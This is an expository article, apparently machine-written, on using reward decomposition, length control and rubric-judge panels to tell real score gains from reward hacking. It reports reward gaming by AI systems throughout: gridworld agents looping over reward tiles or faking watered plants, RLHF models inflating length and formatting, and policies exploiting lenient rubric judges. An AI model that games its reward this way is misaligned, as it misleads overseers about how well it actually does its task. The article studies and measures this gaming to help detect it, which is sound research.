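# Reward Decomposition for Detecting Score Gains That Are Not Improvements

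## How one score is built from several, and what the total can hide

Reward decomposition splits the single score that a system is optimising into the separate measurements that make it up. Researchers first used it to make learning faster, and later to explain why a system chose one action over another. It also helps in judging AI systems, because a score can rise when a system gets better at its task or when it finds a way to collect points without improving, and the total alone doesn't show which happened.

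The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. For a language model, the state can be a prompt, the action a whole answer, and the reward a score from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model.

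Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train on something they can measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true quality of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward, the score used in its place. Reward hacking is optimisation that raises $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ stagnates or falls. The formal theory of Joar Skalse and colleagues is narrower and requires $r^*$ to fall. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that were rare in the examples used to build the grader, and on these the proxy can stop tracking true quality. A grader also discards information, so a flawed one may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark.

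Catching reward hacking requires a measurement that plays no part in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included one in an early benchmark of small games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each game has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which captures what the designers want. In the boat race game, the agent should sail clockwise round a track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The performance function counts net clockwise progress. An agent that steps back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much reward as one that sails properly, but makes no net progress. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time on the games. With some tuning, both learned to raise the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on hidden performance in the games where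 the two functions differ.

Language models can develop the same gap between visible and hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward alone. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap. After training on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about +22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with about +50 for completing laps. Budget limits ended the 14-billion run before it had fully converged, so its final rewards are less certain than the existence of the gap.

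Leike and colleagues could write down a hidden performance function, $r^*$, because they had built the world it describes. Nobody has $r^*$ outside a toy world, but people often have a score that adds up several imperfect measurements, and they can look at each measurement separately.

### Splitting the reward into channels

Many rewards are sums already. The reward for the video game Dota 2, as Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out, adds up more than ten quantities, among them kills, deaths and net worth. An additive decomposition keeps such parts visible:

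$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c} R_c(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ indexes the channels, the components measured and reported separately. If a channel has a weight, $R_c$ includes it.

An agent that plans ahead cares about more than the next reward. The quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on, usually with later rewards discounted. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so this quantity splits in the same way:

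$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q^\pi_c$ is the future reward that the agent can expect from channel $c$ alone. The identity holds only if every term refers to the same policy $\pi$, a condition that was central to much of the method's early history.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each channel its own learner. An arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. The system reaches a globally optimal policy if each learner runs Sarsa, which values an action by what the agent actually goes on to do. Running Q-learning separately in each learner does not produce a globally optimal policy, because every learner then computes its values as though its own channel alone would decide all later actions.

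van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that flaw in exchange for speed. A single channel usually depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its values much easier to learn. For the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man they gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function, and the agent scored 25,304 points under the usual fixed-start evaluation, against 6,673 for the best earlier method and 15,693 for a human player.

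Van Seijen and colleagues then set out to exploit a weakness in the evaluation metric. The fixed-start evaluation should have introduced some randomness, so that methods that generalise would score higher, but Ms. Pac-Man begins the same way every time. They had the agent record each sequence of actions that cleared a level without losing a life, and replay it when the same level came round again. The score rose to 999,990, the most the counter can show before it rolls over to zero. The agent did earn these points, but the fortyfold rise was worthless as a measure of generalisation, and the researchers noted that the memory does not generalise. This is a clear case of distortion, a rise in a measured score without a matching rise in the quality it should measure.

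The word "channel" was in use by 2019, when Lin, Zhao and colleagues wrote of a "multiple reward channel" in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. The paper is about splitting a reward whose parts nobody has specified in advance.

### From faster learning to explanation

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, credit the move from speed to explanation to Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, who learned a separate Q-function for each meaningful type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues developed the idea in 2019. Their reward difference explanation compares two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the same state, channel by channel:

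$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for $a_1$, a negative entry is a reason against it, and the entries add up to the agent's overall preference. When there are many channels, a reader can look at the smallest set of positive entries that outweighs all the negative ones combined. For entries of +5, +2, +1 and −4, that set contains only the +5.

They tried this on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a craft's engines to land it safely. The reward has terms for crashing, landing and fuel, and also shaping terms, which designers add to guide learning, such as points for getting closer to the pad. The trained agents landed consistently, but the channel view showed that shaping terms drove almost all of their decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. A total score would not have shown this. The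 result shows that the reward that steers a policy can be far from the reward its designers care about, though it isn't a case of reward hacking, since the craft did land.

The same work shows how splitting the score can mislead. In a small grid game, an agent trained by van Seijen's method stands directly below a treasure and walks into the wall beside it until the game ends. The "treasure" values are calculated as if the agent will collect the treasure next, and the "gold" values as if it will first collect some gold. Moving up to the treasure ends the game and forfeits the gold, so walking into the wall has the higher total. Juozapaitis and colleagues removed the inconsistency by finding the action with the best total and updating every channel as if the agent takes that action. They proved that, when the values are stored in a table, this procedure converges to an optimal policy with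 correct values for every channel.

Seeing the separate channels helps people understand an agent, within limits. Anderson and colleagues had 124 non-experts watch an agent play a strategy game, and those who saw a bar for each channel described the agent's method better than those who did not. But only participants who saw both the bars and a map of the agent's attention did significantly better than the group given no explanation. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two further user studies in which such bars helped people work out which goals an agent put first. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and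 colleagues, 2022) cautions that seeing the channels is not yet enough to know what to change.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is simpler for a language model that writes one answer and gets one score. There are no later steps, so the expected future reward is just the expected score. One can then compare two versions of a model channel by channel, as Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions.

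A hypothetical model answers questions from a set of documents. Its score is correctness plus half of format (whether the answer follows the requested layout) plus half of grounding (whether the documents support its claims). After a round of training, someone also measures grounding with a check that was not used in the training.

| | Weight | Before | After | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
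| Correctness | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Format | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Grounding, as the grader scored it | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| **Total score** | | **0.90** | **1.25** | **+0.35** |
| Grounding, independent check | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| **Total with checked grounding** | | **0.90** | **1.05** | **+0.15** |

The total rose by 0.35, or nearly 40 per cent. If the independent check is right, grounding should have lowered the total by 0.05 instead of raising it by 0.15, so 0.20 of the gain is false. The other 0.15 is format's gain of 0.25 minus the losses in correctness and grounding. The model now formats its answers much better, but it gets fewer of them right and supports them less well.

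Correctness and format show a trade. Both readings may be accurate, but the model has given up a little correctness for a large gain in format. Whether that is bad depends on how seriously one takes the weights. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a rise of 0.10 in format makes up for a fall of 0.05 in correctness. If the designers meant that, the exchange is an improvement by their own standards. If someone picked 0.5 just to get training started, the exchange is a distortion, because the total rose and the quality the designers had in mind did not. Septon and colleagues produced such trades deliberately by training simulated drivers on the same three channels with different weights. One driver kept mostly to the right-hand lane, and another mostly sped up. Printing the channels next to the total is enough to spot a trade.

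Grounding is different because the channel's own score is wrong. Perhaps the grader gives credit for citations, and the model has learned to attach one to every sentence whether or not the cited page supports it. Splitting the total does not expose this, and can even reassure people because two of the three channels now show large gains. Only a second measurement of the same quality, called a reference measure, reveals the error. The gridworlds include a clear example in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested GPT-5-mini on this game without training it on the task first, and it averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41.

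Decomposition also misses any loss that no channel measures. Suppose that after training, the model no longer acknowledges when the documents do not contain an answer. None of the three channels measures this, so neither the 1.25 nor the corrected 1.05 changes. In another of the gridworlds, the agent earns its reward for reaching a goal, and a box stands in the way. Pushing the box into a corner does not affect the visible reward but lowers hidden performance by 10 points; leaving it against a wall lowers hidden performance by 5. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 32.32 on visible reward and 22.82 on hidden performance. If the text version keeps the original penalties, a gap of 9.5 means that the box ended up in a corner in at least nine games out of ten. Splitting the visible reward into channels cannot reveal this loss, because the visible reward does not include the penalty for the box's position.

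Whether a fault counts as a false reading or a missing channel depends partly on labels. In the boat race, if the designers call the arrow points "progress round the track", the reading is false and the remedy is to repair the measurement. If they call them "arrow tiles entered", the reading is accurate but the reward has no channel for progress, and the remedy is to add one.

All the methods that use decomposition in this way count a gain made by distortion as a failure, because it is evidence about the scoring and not about the task. Evaluators can still disagree about how to apply this rule. One will subtract the false 0.20 and credit the model with the remaining 0.15. Another will refuse to credit the 0.15 too, because no improvement in layout should make up for wrong answers. A stricter practice voids the whole result, much as the evaluation organisation METR can count a pass obtained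 by cheating as a failed run. Subtraction keeps more information, but it is a weak deterrent if the corrected score feeds back into training, because a policy that inflates a channel loses only the inflated part if caught and otherwise keeps everything. Voiding removes that advantage, but it discards real progress along with the false and makes every mistaken accusation more damaging.

Calling a gain a failure assigns no blame to the agent. The boat has made no progress round the track, whatever the agent could have known. Leike and colleagues consider the objection that the rule is unfair, asking how an agent could know that moving back and forth over one arrow tile is not a legitimate way to earn the reward. They answer that designers are likely to specify faulty rewards in real, safety-critical settings too, and that some algorithms can find the intended behaviour despite them.

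## Dividing a measured gain by its sources

One way to handle a score that mixes real and false gains is to keep the score but attribute each gain to its sources afterwards. Developers can then still use a single number, which both training and ranking models require. In its simplest form, attribution needs only stored answers and their scores, so it works on a model that has finished training and can include a suspected source of false gains that nobody thought of beforehand. Much of the research concerns one suspected source, answer length, which a program can count exactly.

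Researchers began to suspect answer length as a source of score gains in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to raise the reward model's score. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from their starting point, limits this change. By 2023 several groups had noticed that answers grew longer during this training, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm.

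### Sorting answers by length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain came from the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

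They sorted the answers from before and after reinforcement learning into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by bucket size:

$$\text{NRG}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in that bucket from both models, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Dividing NRG by the total rise in reward gives the share of the gain that a shift towards longer answers does not explain.

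Suppose answers fall into two buckets, short and long. Short answers score 0.20 before training and 0.25 after, while long answers score 0.80 before and 0.85 after. The share of short answers falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The average score therefore rises from 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32 to 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.73, a gain of 0.41. Scores within each bucket rise by only 0.05, which accounts for 12 per cent of the gain. The other 0.36 comes from 60 per cent of the answers moving to a bucket that scores 0.60 higher.

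The choice of weights does not affect this split because both buckets improved equally. If short answers had stayed at 0.20 and long ones had risen to 0.90, the total gain would be 0.44. The within-bucket part would then be 0.02 using the old mix of lengths as weights, 0.08 using the new mix, and 0.05 using the two pooled, which is Singhal and colleagues' convention. Its share of the total gain would range from 5 to 18 per cent depending on the weights.

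| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share within buckets | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share within buckets, stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

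The low WebGPT figure of 2.0 per cent rests on little data, because answers there more than doubled in length and so few buckets held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share on WebGPT rose to 15.1 per cent, though of a total gain of only 0.20. Stack's share is high partly because its answers were near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

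Buckets also can't establish cause. A trained model may write short answers only to easy questions, in which case a bucket compares different questions as well as different models. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment too. They removed the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

which is highest when answer $y$ has the target length $L$ (156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack, 120 on RLCD). A panel of language models, standing in for human raters, then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. As the last two rows of the table show, a reward with no information about content did about as well as one learned from preferences.

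A preference for long answers among the judges can't be the whole explanation, because Singhal and colleagues also took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, against 118 after length-only training, but they won only 48 per cent of comparisons. On RLCD, too, they were longer and won less often. Length-only training also did worse on both datasets without the KL penalty. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. If they are right, training for length alone added some real content, and the control is weaker evidence against the original gain than it first appears.

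The reward models were the main source of the bias. Among answers to the same question, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for always picking the longer answer. But training doesn't have to make answers longer. Balancing the Stack preferences by length produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than the starting model, averaging 148 tokens, and beat the normally trained model in 57 per cent of comparisons.

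### Taking length out of a win rate

Regression can make use of answers that share a bucket with no others. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They fitted the judge's preferences with three terms:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

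The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term captures the general difference between model $m$ and baseline $b$. The middle term captures the effect of length, where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers and std is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh flattens out, extra length counts for less as the length difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. After fitting this regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. This estimates the win rate model $m$ would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

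They tested the correction by asking models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. On the original benchmark, the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 per cent when brief to 64.3 per cent when verbose. With length control, the range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07). Many proprietary models, which tend to write shorter answers, moved up, and open models trained with RLHF dropped the most.

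A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. A simple regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts excellent results at equal length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Adding a mild penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent. Averaging separately over answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, much as Singhal and colleagues' buckets do, was far more vulnerable, with the same trick gaining 40.8 points, against 8.5 for the penalised regression.

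### A separate output for length

Other researchers separate the effect of length inside the reward model, before the policy trains on it. In an early version of this approach, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a large reward model was trained jointly with a much smaller one. The researchers added noise to the small model's input and gave it a higher learning rate, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length and the large model would learn the rest. They then used only the large model for reinforcement learning. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with one family of models, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with another.

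Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, target length directly. Their reward model has a quality output $r^Q$ and a length output $r^L$, and the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss, which training minimises, separates them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left|\rho(r^Q,\text{len})\right|-\rho(r^L,\text{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss drives the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation with length towards one. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The researchers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output alone.

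The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy at predicting people's choices dropped only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. Eight students compared answers of similar average length and preferred those from policies trained this way. Subtracting a penalty for each token helped less.

The quality output still favours longer answers, despite its near-zero correlation with length. When people had chosen the shorter answer, it agreed with them 45.4 per cent of the time, up from 39.3 for an ordinary reward model but still below chance. When they had chosen the longer one, it agreed 82.4 per cent of the time. People chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality output favours the longer answer in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with about 78 for the ordinary model. The correlation may hide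 this preference between answers to the same question because it pools answers to different questions.

### Splitting a learned reward into features

Controlling for length helps only to the extent that length was the right feature to suspect. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for the channels inside a reward instead of naming them at the start. They need only answers from the model before and after RLHF, not access to the reward that trained it. They train a new reward network to distinguish, for each prompt, one answer by the trained model from four by the original. The network learns a reward that would explain the change in behaviour.

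They then split this reward with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. The final layer of the reward network is linear, so the score becomes a sum:

$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+c$$

In this sum $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\omega_i$ is its fixed effect on the reward and $c$ is a constant. To find the features that drive reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues use a set of about 100 to 500 answers already labelled as hacked. They compare each feature's average contribution on those answers, $\bar H_i$, with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on answers in general:

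$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A feature counts as a hacking feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and the index $H_i$ exceeds 2.0. For example, a hypothetical feature for repeating the question that usually adds 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked answers would have an index of 3. A relevance feature that usually adds 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 2.0 on hacked answers would have an index of only 0.2. The hacking features together form the hacking part of the reward, and the rest is the clean part.

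In tests where Beigi and colleagues knew the original reward, the reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen clean one. The method's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules. The advantage was smallest for length bias, where the method reached 0.88 and a simple rule reached 0.79. But the method also broke length bias down into 22 features, which the researchers grouped as wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. In the abstract, they claim over 90 per cent precision in identifying hacking features, but that figure is missing from the results tables. The area under the precision-recall curve for hacked answers in those tables is 0.78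 to 0.84.

The split can also guide repairs. Retraining on the clean part minus the hacking part cut the gap between the proxy reward and a stronger "gold" reward from 1.86 to 0.41, and raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38. But the researchers acknowledge that someone must already know what hacking looks like to label the examples. The method can therefore find the features behind a known fault, but it is much less useful against an unexpected one.

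### Length and style in recent models

Training on a reward model can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. But a version that rescales the reward according to length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so longer answers can explain almost none of that gain.

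*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) uses a regression on the same benchmark to remove the effects of both length and markdown formatting. This lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left their order unchanged. Some researchers now routinely report length alongside the win rate. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the better-scoring model also wrote shorter answers, and the researchers take this as confirmation that its gains came from quality and not verbosity. Shorter answers rule out length as the source of the gains, but not formatting, tone or anything else that might please a judge.

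Formatting can affect scores even when the task has a correct answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a model's internal features during short training runs on mathematics problems. The features whose activity rose most closely with reward mostly responded to paragraph breaks, markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Tests on separately trained models suggest that these short runs mainly made the final answer easier to extract. A model's pass rate can therefore rise even if its reasoning has not improved.

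It is harder to say how much each element of style adds to the reward, because the elements overlap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, deleted formatting from 18,537 answers and recorded how far the reward fell. Removing headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum. The extra 0.283 can't be assigned to either element alone. Headers and bold type account for 0.174 of the loss if they are removed first, but 0.457 if they are removed after the list markers. Anyone reporting the two elements in separate rows of a table would have to choose between these numbers or add a third row for the overlap.

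Deletion can't isolate the effect of length on reward, because an answer can't be shortened without removing some of its text. When the same researchers edited the reward model and trained policies on the result, a forecast based on the effect of deleting each feature explained 50 per cent of the change in the policies' behaviour. A forecast based on how each feature varied with the change in reward, across answers to the same prompt, explained 82 per cent. Length accounted for most of the difference between the two forecasts.

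Most of this evidence comes from chat models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that nobody had tested whether length inflates quality scores in the same way for models that work with both images and text.

### When a longer answer is a better one

Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer may be more informative. One of their examples supports this. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the WebGPT model chose paper and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and added a long paragraph about the other options. The two answers fall into different length buckets, so the method counts any difference in their reward as a shift in length, even though the answer went from wrong to right. In another example, a one-sentence explanation of why adults do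 not roll out of bed grew into a long paragraph that calls it mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". The method treats both cases alike, so attributing a gain to length does not show whether the answer improved.

Regression has the same limitation. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, meaning a route by which a model influences the judge without being better, but they assume this rather than infer it from the data. If a model writes more because it knows more, setting the length term to zero can remove credit for the extra facts along with the extra length. Agreement with Chatbot Arena is some evidence that the correction helps on the whole, but Dubois and colleagues recognise that Arena voters may also be swayed by appearances. They also describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

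The value of length also depends on the task. When Shen and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, a model trained with a KL penalty averaged 51 tokens and won 58 per cent of comparisons with a model trained without one, which averaged 220. In other cases, quality seems to rise with length. At the 7-billion-parameter size, models trained with *GIFT* (2025), a method that normalises the reward by the square root of length, averaged 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 for a standard algorithm. They also had a higher length-controlled win rate, 48.77 per cent against 35.33, so a developer who treated all the extra length as distortion would have rejected the better model.

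Another option is to check whether answers are as long as good answers tend to be. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares model answers with expert demonstrations. In one test, training with a fixed learned reward, whose correlation with length exceeded 0.9, produced answers whose normalised distance from the experts' lengths was 0.46 to 0.48. With a reward updated during training, the distance was 0.07 to 0.09. Reward may still correlate with length under this standard, because experts also write more when a question needs it.

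## Checking each channel against a judge the system was not trained on

Unlike length, a channel such as accuracy needs a grader, and the grader can be wrong, as it was about grounding in the worked example. Some researchers therefore give a channel's reading little weight until a reference measure confirms it. The most detailed work on this idea uses rubrics, because a rubric breaks one score into dozens of yes-or-no checks that a second judge can repeat.

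### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric lists weighted criteria for answering a particular prompt, such as giving at least three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. A language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these marks into a reward as follows:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

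Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them. The reward ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: the answer tells the user to call an ambulance (+5), it gives two warning signs with a reason for each (+3), and it recommends an unnecessary test (−2). An answer earns the last 2 points by not recommending the test. If it also tells the user to call an ambulance but lists two signs without reasons, it should score (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge credits the signs despite the missing reasons, the answer scores 1.0, and the policy gets no extra reward for adding the reasons.

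*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) distinguishes over-acceptance, where the judge credits a criterion that a human would not, from over-rejection, where it denies credit that a human would give. Over-rejection can slow learning, but over-acceptance is worse in a training reward because it can reinforce answers that fail the rubric.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. They ran the training twice in each domain, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. The training judge's reward and the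 panel's reward use the same formula, so any gap between them comes from the grading.

To see what training was adding, the researchers graded answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the checkpoint before. The indicator $N$ is 1 for such a criterion and 0 otherwise. A second indicator, $J$, is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion at checkpoint $t$. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel rejects:

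$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

The sums run over prompts $i$ and criteria $k$. If the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30 per cent. If two of the three panel members also reject the criterion with weight 2, the rate stays at 30 per cent, although a majority rule would raise it to 50 per cent.

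| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly accepted | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly rejected | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
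| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the credit the policy had newly learned to earn was credit no panel member would have given. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak judge agreed with the panel 83 per cent of the time, yet 39 per cent of its new credits were wrong at the start, mainly because the untrained model met so few criteria. The model's panel reward in medicine was about 0.25. If the panel accepts 25 criteria in every 100, the weak judge misses about 7 of them and wrongly accepts about 10 others, so it credits roughly 28, of which 36 per cent are mistakes. The same calculation gives 43 per cent in science, but the measured figure was 63 per cent, so the new credits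 there were wrong more often than the judge's credits were on average.

The exploitation rate is also a share, so it can rise when real improvements become rarer, even if false ones do not become more common. And because the definition looks back only one checkpoint, a criterion that alternates between credited and uncredited counts as new each time it returns. The panel's own reward gives a sense of the scale. In the weak medical run, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. By the panel's scoring, the policy finished better than it began, but the later training made it slightly worse.

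A check with different questions and rubrics gave similar results. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They report a loss of 25 per cent of the earlier gain, but their listed scores imply about 19 per cent. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so these differences may partly reflect chance.

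The panel tests only how the judge applied the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is sound. When the same three models compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the policy from the strong medical run on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

### Three kinds of judging error

The disputed credits show how the training judges went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 from the four runs, had GPT-5.4 describe the structural reason for each, and sorted the descriptions into three groups.

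In 36.0 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them, as with the missing reasons in the chest-pain example. In 34.6 per cent, the judge treated something unstated as though the answer had stated it. For instance, it might infer a claim from context, or credit a recommendation when the criterion also required an explanation. In the other 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted a related concept, or merely the right topic, in place of the precise claim.

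The grading instructions explicitly prohibited the first error. Every judge had to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, except for examples listed after words such as "including".

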